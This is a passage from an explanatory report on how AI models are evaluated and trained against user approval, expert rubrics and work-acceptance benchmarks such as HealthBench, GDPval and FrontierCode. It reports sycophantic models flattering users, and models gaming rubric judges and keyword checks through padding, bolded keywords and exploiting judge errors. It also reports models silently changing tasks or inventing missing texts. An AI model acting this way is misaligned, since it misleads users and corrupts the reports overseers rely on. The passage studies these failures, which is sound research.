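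Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed with a model a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Some participants may have been right, so being less willing to reconcile is not always a worse decision. But the sycophantic model agreed with people whether or not they were right, and they still became more sure of themselves. Anyone who compared these models by user ratings would have picked the one that made people's judgement depend less on the facts.

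*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and short conversations with the agreeable ones made their views more extreme and confident. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

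That last finding suggests that users may not reliably mark sycophantic answers down. The GPT-4o update was so blatant that users complained within days, but a model that flatters more skilfully may get no complaints, because its users take agreement for fairness. Both teams measured attitudes soon after the conversations, though, so their results don't show whether people would change their minds about the answers, or tire of the flattery, over a longer period.

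### The case for trusting approval

The Arena's operators defend optimising for votes. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they told critics that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". There are good arguments for this view. Unlike a hired labeller, the voter knows what the request was for. An expert who overrules the vote may just be replacing the user's taste with their own. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching on the weekend it decided to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

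These reasons support collecting reactions more strongly than they support training on them. Before training, users mostly give a thumbs-up to answers that helped. Training on those reactions also rewards anything else that attracts a thumbs-up, so a thumbs-up becomes weaker evidence that the answer helped. Heavy optimisation exploited flaws in Stiennon and colleagues' reward models in the same way.

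### Correcting approval afterwards

One remedy is to ask users to judge a response later, once they have seen its results. A tenant who loved a furious letter to the landlord, for example, may think less of it when the landlord replies. In its first account, OpenAI said that it would change its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

Much depends on how the developer measures long-term satisfaction. The easiest measure is whether people come back, but Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so counting return visits would repeat the mistake on a longer timescale. Asking users whether the heating works is a better test, but few will report back.

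Developers can also ask for a more careful judgement of the same answer. Chiang and colleagues had students fact-check Arena answers, and OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update that its A/B test did not show. That is only one case, however, and OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their vague unease against thousands of user clicks.

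### Writing the target down

Developers can instead state what they want from a model and treat user approval as one piece of evidence about whether they got it. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Stating a target does not ensure that a model meets it. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI did not test for it before launch. *SpecEval* (2025) cites that update as an example of the gap between developers' published promises and their models' behaviour.

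OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, but the model has to use judgement when they don't cover a situation.

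In the new text, OpenAI explicitly rejects approval as the goal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgement with the model's. OpenAI says the model should instead consider how users might respond if they had the relevant facts or time to think, and raise those points with them. It must not treat its guess about what they would decide as a decision they have made. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it, so the model can mention this and help them reflect. By the same reasoning, it should warn the tenant about eviction but let them decide about the letter.

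The Spec gives several examples of how to infer intent from context:

- A user comparing job offers has said before that predictable hours matter. The model may use this, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.
- A user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note, not ignore the allergy or silently pass it on to the restaurant.
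- A user who once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' views and not slant the news to please them.

User feedback still matters in this scheme. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules, and Infobae reports that it now treats feedback and context as evidence of how each person likes to be answered. Objectivity is a firmer default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. A thumbs-up can therefore be evidence that a user likes short answers, but not that they want the model to confirm their political views.

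Mowshowitz finds the document solid but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. He is more interested in the example of a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under the Spec, the model should check first, but it should place the order if the user says they want the cake despite the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz would let users make the earlier instruction more binding. Both requests are clear and come from the same person, so the disagreement is over which one expresses what the user wants, and feedback on the cake would not settle that.

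A stated target also reflects the aims of whoever states it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that "human intent" in the Spec covers the intentions of OpenAI and of developers who build on its models. Users direct the model only within the limits those two set. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world to check its choices against outside opinion. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the Spec and that OpenAI changed some rules where they did not. The survey also measured approval, but of rules considered in advance rather than of an answer that had just pleased someone.

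OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. In OpenAI's tests against an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. The older GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant complied noticeably less than the reasoning models of their time. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the Spec, because OpenAI trained the older models before writing some of the rules it tested them on.

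## 2025 to 2026: expert rubrics and acceptance of finished work

General principles like those in OpenAI's Model Spec are too broad to determine whether a particular answer is good, so developers increasingly use rubrics, which list the criteria an answer to a particular request should meet. In 2024, WildBench gave its judge a checklist for each task, but language models drafted the checklists and the judge still chose the overall grade. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI had physicians write the criteria and used a fixed formula to calculate a score from the criteria each answer met.

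### Scoring an answer in HealthBench

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message from a patient, a clinician or another user. Each conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) gives two examples: an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The conversations the paper used had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

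A language model, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is

score = (points of all the criteria met) / (sum of the positive points).

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which a clinician asks for help with a haemophilia patient. The patient is bleeding into a joint, and his blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment with clotting factor.

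| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first two sentences | +10 | no | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | no | 0 |

The answer earns −3 of a possible 25 points, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have earned 17 points, or 0.68. Including that sentence earns 10 points and omitting it loses 10, so the physicians made it worth 20 points, and giving one sentence that much weight was not possible with BLEU.

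Evaluators handle negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues set each one to zero before averaging. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the later HealthBench Professional, averages first, then adjusts the mean only if it falls outside the scale. For two answers that score −0.12 and 0.80, the first method gives 0.40 and the second gives 0.34.

HealthBench Professional has 525 cases from clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reprints a chart of scores on the benchmark. Physicians score 43.7 out of 100, even with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scores 48.1, and the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scores 59.0.

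The physicians didn't necessarily answer badly, because they had to guess which points a colleague had listed, much as a translator scored by BLEU has to guess the words of a reference. The Decoder also asks how much of the product's 11-point lead over plain GPT-5.4 comes from its clinical features and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

A rubric is more informative than a vote because it separates kinds of failure. Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and graded the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where physicians had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

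### Does the judge agree with physicians?

HealthBench measures agreement with macro-F1, for which *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives the formula. For the criteria that a physician marked as met,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the criteria that physician and judge both mark as met, FP those that only the judge does, and FN those that only the physician does. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for the criteria marked as not met. The averaging guards against lazy judges. If physicians mark 80 of 100 criteria as met and a judge marks all 100, the two agree 80% of the time, but the judge's macro-F1 is only 0.44.

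On 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 between one physician and another. The judge seems about as good as an extra physician, though contested items tend to make a judge look better than it is. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements are ties. Differences between physicians and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of that variation may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

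### Rubrics as training rewards

A rubric score can also serve as a reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for an answer as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With a single criterion, "the final answer matches the key", this becomes the reward that DeepSeek used for mathematics. Rubrics therefore extend the answer key to questions where a good answer has several parts.

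Physicians' time is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of the rubrics from reference answers. One question is about how much bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric lists "about 150" as an essential criterion, along with others such as explaining why the first dose is only partial. An answer can meet these criteria in any wording, but an error in the reference answer would carry over into the rubric.

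The table shows one experiment, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained using DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The trained model was then tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A judge's grade after comparison with a reference | 31.7% |
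| A model-written rubric, without a reference | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall grade, which had worked better in the main experiments than adding up the weights. Reference answers improved the results both with and without a rubric. Much of the expertise still comes from the reference, although it is no longer part of the scoring.

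GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the main HealthBench tests, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. Multiple-choice science questions are a more independent test. On those, training with rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 7% over training on grades given without them, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Developers can also combine rewards based on answer keys for closed problems with rewards based on rubrics for open questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which the combination did better than either alone.

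### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, 2026) documents how this training goes wrong. The team trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they showed three stronger models the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit.

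In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The model was increasingly learning to earn credit through the judge's mistakes. Its HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

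In the largest group of mistakes, 36%, the judge gave credit for an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. Careful rubric writing might prevent many of these. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a language model flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as combining separate requirements, and 65.4% as misaligned or rigid. These rates are rough, because the paper found that the number of combined criteria detected depends strongly on which model does the checking.

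The second problem, that the rubric leaves things out, remained even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare the model's answers from before and after medical training that used the better judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

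The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded, so a model can gain points by adding material. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of the weight on correctness and omission, but the pattern was similar there.

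Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation correlational, and language models rather than people compared the answers. Such judges have a known bias towards long answers, but it can't explain the result because it would have favoured the trained model. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that removing the negative criteria from their model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspected that good negative criteria are hard to generate because the writer has to foresee the model's errors.

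*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that quality outside the training subject rises and then falls, as it did with Stiennon and colleagues' reward models. It addresses this by scoring each answer on a random part of the rubric, which makes individual criteria harder to exploit but can't penalise an error that no criterion covers.

### Errors that nobody listed

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for such errors in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took medical answers written by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. In their opening example, the altered answer recommends a hundred times the safe dose and gets practically the same score. Many other errors also left the score unchanged on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and 80.3% of their verdicts were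 that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

Rubrics worked best when they included specific facts to check. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. For the hardest errors, very specific rubrics reached 0.792, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Removing the fact-checking criteria lowered the result to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

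Adding criteria for known errors helps, but somebody has to think of the errors first. Checking an answer's claims against retrieved documents catches some errors that the rubric misses, although it also flags answers with no inserted error. Similarly, if a rubric for the tenant's letter required only the fault, the date, a deadline and a civil tone, a letter that cites a nonexistent law could still get full marks.

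### GDPval: the professional as opponent

A person who judges a whole piece of work can notice faults that a checklist leaves out. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compare a model's work with a professional's and judge which is better. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries with references in the same way, but the tasks in *GDPval* are much larger. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Each task has a request and a finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and takes a professional seven hours on average.

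For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the unlabelled products, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Ties count in the model's favour, so this is slightly further from parity than it looks. Two equally good professionals who tied 10% of the time would each score 55%.

Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The experts may have recognised some of the models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and with OpenAI's automatic grader 66% of the time. OpenAI still recommends human grading.

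A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, with roughly 3% catastrophic. In 23% of cases, they preferred the model's work.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves someone who tries it once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

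expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) · professional's time,

where w is the chance that the model's work beats the professional's. The average task in this set took 404 minutes, reviewing took 109, and GPT-5 won outright 39% of the time. With a few minutes for the model to run, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. A model that won less than about 28% of the time would have cost its user time.

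These results are for 2025 models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, when Claude Fable 5 came out in mid-2026, it led GDPval-AA, the version of GDPval run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A lead over other models doesn't show how often Fable 5 matches a professional, so this result can't be compared with the 47.6%.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Freelancers took an average of 28.9 hours to complete each project, and the median cost was $200.

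Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project but dropped this approach because work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Instead, evaluators read the brief, compare the AI's files with the freelancer's, and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

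In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects acceptably, within weeks of Opus 4.1 scoring 47.6% on GDPval. The freelance projects take longer than GDPval's tasks, and fewer of them consist of writing, research or programming, which models were already fairly good at. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the 230 projects in the private test set, the increase from 2.5% to 41.3% means going from about 6 acceptable results to 95.

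The original evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but two people who each failed 97.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on borderline work, and that agreement matters more now that the best agent passes so many projects.

### FrontierCode: would the maintainer merge it?

The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change and decide whether to accept it and merge it into the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built around that decision. Maintainers of 36 projects set the tasks and wrote the criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

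Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that the maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. A language model can adapt the tests to a solution's function names and error messages so that they don't reject valid code, as SWE-bench Verified's unit tests often did. Task authors also test their own rubrics by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution and by writing a correct one that the rubric might reject.

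In one task, the maintainer wants every warning to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each multi-line warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output is the same either way, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The solution failed a blocker, so it scored 0.

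That rule is strict but fairer than the SWE-bench test that required an unstated function name, because a good programmer could work out why someone would want all warnings in one place.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the standards higher, and describes inferring user intent and respecting unstated constraints as skills that models still lack. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Fable 5.2 later reached 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. At least 49.1% of its solutions must have cleared the blockers, and probably more, because a solution that clears them can still score less than 100%. The score is therefore not the percentage of its changes that maintainers would merge.

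The maintainers don't review each new solution, so the result is a prediction from criteria they wrote in advance. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't memorise them, but this also stops outsiders from auditing the criteria the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

### Whose intent?

None of these benchmarks uses the judgment of the person who needed the work. HealthBench applies the medical profession's standards, which can conflict with what the user requests. In another case from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. The rubric awards points for expressing uncertainty and recommending professional advice. The user might well give such an answer a thumbs-down, but it is the better answer. Here the rubric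 protects against the sycophancy that training on approval can produce.

The profession's view of good work is less obviously right when the stakes are low or the user has unusual needs. GDPval's graders know what good work looks like in their occupation, but not why a particular manager wanted a slide deck. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the user's view because its evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work, but they have to imagine that client. The freelancer supplied the brief, and the evaluators never meet the person who paid for the project.

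FrontierCode comes closest, because the same maintainer sets the task, writes the criteria and knows what it will take to maintain the code. Its prompts are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the model has to infer some of what the maintainer wants by reading the code.

The other two work benchmarks mostly leave out that step. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need contact with a client, and GDPval provides a full brief for each task and allows only one attempt. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as specified about as clearly as real work. This may be true of the written assignments, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to find out what the assignment is.

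They tested this by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

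## 2025 to 2026: measuring whether a model grasps a single request

A model can fail one of GDPval's shortened tasks because it misread the request or because it couldn't do the work, and the score is the same either way. Other benchmarks try to isolate how well a model understands a single request. The oldest check only whether the response follows what the user wrote, while some newer ones try to measure whether the model understood what the user meant.

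### Checking stated constraints

IFEval, the test on which many models did worse when they reasoned first, covers the most literal part of a user's intent. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or a fixed closing phrase. They avoided instructions like "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what counts as meeting them. The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with one to three checkable instructions.

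Even these checks can misjudge an answer. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, a plain text comparison fails it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score, which accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The loose score can wrongly pass an answer, since removing a line can bring an overlong answer under its limit. In 2023 GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

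By 2025 IFEval was largely saturated, and some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced a successor, IFBench, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. It has 58 new types of instruction, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop, but they also chose the new instructions to be challenging, which would also lower scores.

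A worse problem is that a model can satisfy the checks and ignore the question. In one of their examples, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for every 1-yuan price cut. The user asks which cut maximises profit, and wants an answer of at least 972 words that includes "interview" five times and a few other keywords. A model that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained on such checks repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never mentioned a price.

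The same kind of training raised the IFEval score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 81.1 to 92.2 but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a bonus for answers that a reward model also scored highly brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but the IFEval score then rose only to 86.1.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, instead treat the task itself as one of the constraints. In their benchmark, a model drafts a document, usually from an outline, and each section has its own requirements. A program checks requirements such as language and keywords, and a language model checks whether the section covers the required content. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the outlined documents, Kimi K3 0.95 and Claude Fable 5 0.88.

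Prompts without an outline, where every constraint applies to the whole text, were harder for these models despite having far fewer constraints. Kimi K3 fell to 0.84, GPT-5.5 to 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 to 0.65. The small GPT-5 nano also scored 0.71, up from 0.59 on the outlined documents, but it is unlikely to understand such requests as well as GPT-5.5 does. Part of the explanation may be that the software that generates the tasks never checks the whole set of constraints for conflicts. For example, one outlined task asks for a section in German that uses the English word "tournament" at least three times.

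The training results are more convincing. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the checks from Pyatkin's team, the model's reward reached the maximum while its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5. Some answers were little more than the required keywords. Training on documents with content requirements didn't cause this, but it improved the model only slightly on complex requests in general. It raised the score on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, by 0.9 points, while training on the keyword-style checks lowered it by 1.8.

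### Splitting a request into constraints

Real requests rarely come with a list of checkable instructions, so someone has to extract the constraints from ordinary sentences. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, had GPT-4o do this and sort them into three groups. Mandatory constraints concern the subject, action, place and time, important ones concern quantities and qualifiers, and optional ones are everything else. They have weights of 3, 2 and 1. GPT-4o then marks each constraint as met or not, and the score is

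score = 10 · (total weight of the constraints met) / (total weight of all constraints).

Suppose a user asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the world. In the paper's example, GPT-4o names Ferdinand Magellan and adds that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. One plausible way to split the request is this:

| Constraint | Group | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
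| Names explorers | mandatory | 3 | yes |
| They sailed around the world | mandatory | 3 | yes |
| They came from Spain | mandatory | 3 | no |
| There are three of them | important | 2 | yes |

The answer earns 8 of 11 points, for a score of 7.3, which the paper classes as partial satisfaction. (The paper treats the answer as factually accurate, although Magellan died before his expedition got home. A stricter grader would fail the second constraint too and give 4.5.)

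The method weights each constraint by its kind, which may have little to do with how much the user cares about it. Another of the paper's requests is for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and "were not born in England or Portugal". The method treats exclusions as optional. If GPT-4o classifies the last condition as an exclusion, an answer that includes Magellan loses 1 point of 12 and scores 9.2, which counts as strong adherence. But a user who rules out explorers born in Portugal probably does so to exclude Magellan.

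### Omitted and misread parts

Hao and colleagues use the term "intent hallucination" for an answer that departs from the request, even if everything in it is true. They built FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 requests, to provoke two forms of intent hallucination, and tested seven models on samples from it.

The first form is omission, where the model ignores part of the request. GPT-4o met every constraint in 49% of its answers to factual questions, 40% of its poems and 38% of its stories. Llama 3 70B did best on the factual questions, at 57%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on poems, at 60%. Checking facts would miss many of these failures, because 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's flawed answers to the factual questions were factually accurate, depending on the topic and difficulty. Models often gave an answer along with a statement that it didn't quite fit, as GPT-4o did with Magellan, especially when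 the wrong answer was famous.

The second form is misinterpretation, where the model responds to something that isn't in the request. To provoke it, the researchers set tasks that needed several texts and left one out, such as a comparison of three articles with only two supplied. A good assistant would point out that a text was missing. GPT-4o's responses were fully satisfactory only 6% to 12% of the time, and no model exceeded 29% on any of the three tasks. Some models invented the missing article. Others changed the task without saying so. When asked how well a response answered a question that wasn't there, they judged how well it summarised the article.

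The paper also reports that performance consistently declines as requests gain constraints, but its table contains exceptions. Llama 3 70B did better on the more constrained questions about culture (66% against 48%) and history (63% against 52%).

To validate the score, people graded 1,000 answers. The constraint score's mean squared error against their grades was 0.50, a typical error of about 0.7 points. When GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10 without the constraints, the mean squared error was 4.72, a typical error of about 2.2 points. This comparison favours the constraint score because the graders were also told to calculate their grades from constraints. The result shows that GPT-4o applies the method much as people do, but not whether the user would agree with the grade.

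### Requirements the user leaves out

A model could meet every stated constraint in a request and still miss something the user took for granted. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this with 205 scenarios in which a simple request carries unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy or avoiding a catastrophic mistake. A language model simulates the environment, and the agent being tested can discover these requirements by exploring it. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

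*AURA* (2026) gives each answer one score for the literal request and another for the need behind it. On 100 requests that hide the real need, a system that took the words literally scored 0.223 out of 1 for covering those needs. An agent that could reason and look things up scored 0.733, and adding a step in which it explicitly inferred the user's intent raised this to 0.804. Most of the improvement came without the extra step. The benefit of that step also seems to depend on worked examples. In one comparison, it raised the score by 0.163 with examples and by 0.035 without them, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

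As in the old telephone-timetable experiments, the researchers decided what the user needed, and real users may not have those needs.

### Asking users what they intended

The direct alternative is to ask people. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, collected 1,846 real requests from 712 people in 23 countries. Participants submitted conversations they had recently had with any of 15 chatbots and chose the intent behind each one from a list:

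| Intent | Cases |
|---|---|
| Get a factual answer | 573 |
| Solve a professional problem | 528 |
| Get advice | 269 |
| Find creative ideas | 193 |
| Leisure | 159 |
| Get help with a text | 124 |

They could also write in an intent of their own, but nobody gave a valid one. The researchers call the result User Reported Scenarios.

GPT-4 grades each answer on five criteria that depend on the user's reported intent. For example, someone who asks for a fact may want a short, accurate reply, while someone looking for ideas wants variety. GPT-4 also receives a reference answer, which it wrote and people checked. The reference counts as 8 points out of 10, so an answer can score above it. On 1,024 of the cases, GPT-4o averaged 8.15 and Claude 3 Opus 7.50.

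Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between these scores and users' own satisfaction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the benchmark measures what users want. The correlation is between two sets of six averages, one for each kind of intent. The satisfaction averages come from a survey in which 420 people rated how satisfied they generally were with chatbots for each kind. They were least satisfied for subjective purposes such as leisure and creative ideas, and the benchmark scores were also lower there. Nobody compared the score of a particular answer with the satisfaction of the person who received it. With only six points, the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.6 to almost 1.

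In a second check, five annotators made 400 comparisons between models' answers, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark. That supports using the benchmark to rank models by general human preference, though the annotators were not the users who made the requests.

The categories are also so broad that the tenant's letter to the landlord would count as help with a text whether the tenant wants a repair or evidence for a legal claim. The researchers acknowledge that a model might score lower for asking which one the tenant wants, because the benchmark grades a single reply and a question doesn't complete the task.

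### Dividing up the variance

Kunievsky and Evans treat intent as a hidden variable. To test whether a model's answers follow the intent rather than the wording, they ask it many versions of a question, repeat each version, and work out why the answers vary, without grading any individual answer.

One of their questions is how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of some activity. Replacing "walking" with "running" changes the intent, and rephrasing the question does not. Suppose a model's average answers are as follows (the numbers are invented):

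| Activity | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 240 | 280 | 260 |
| Running | 600 | 680 | 640 |

Suppose also that repeated answers to the same prompt scatter with a standard deviation of 100, because the model picks its words partly at random. The two activities' averages lie 190 above and below their midpoint, so changing the intent contributes a variance of 190² = 36,100. Changing the wording contributes 20² = 400 for walking and 40² = 1,600 for running, an average of 1,000. The scatter contributes 100² = 10,000. The total variance is 47,100, of which about 77% comes from the intent, 2% from the wording and 21% from the scatter.

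In general, let v be the number in the answer, I the intent and p the exact prompt. The three shares are

IS = Var(E[v | I]) / Var(v),

AS = E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] / Var(v),

MU = E[Var(v | p)] / Var(v).

IS is intent sensitivity, AS is articulation sensitivity, and MU, or "model uncertainty", is the remainder. They add up to 1. Two summary figures follow from them. The meaningful variability share is the part of the explainable variation that comes from intent:

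MVS = IS / (IS + AS).

The Intent Comprehension Index is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS:

ICI = 2 · MVS · IS / (MVS + IS).

If IS is 0.5 and AS is 0.2, MVS is 0.71 and ICI is 0.59. MVS alone would be misleadingly high for a model that gives much the same spread of answers to everything, since such a model also hardly reacts to wording. Its low IS lowers its ICI.

### What the experiment found

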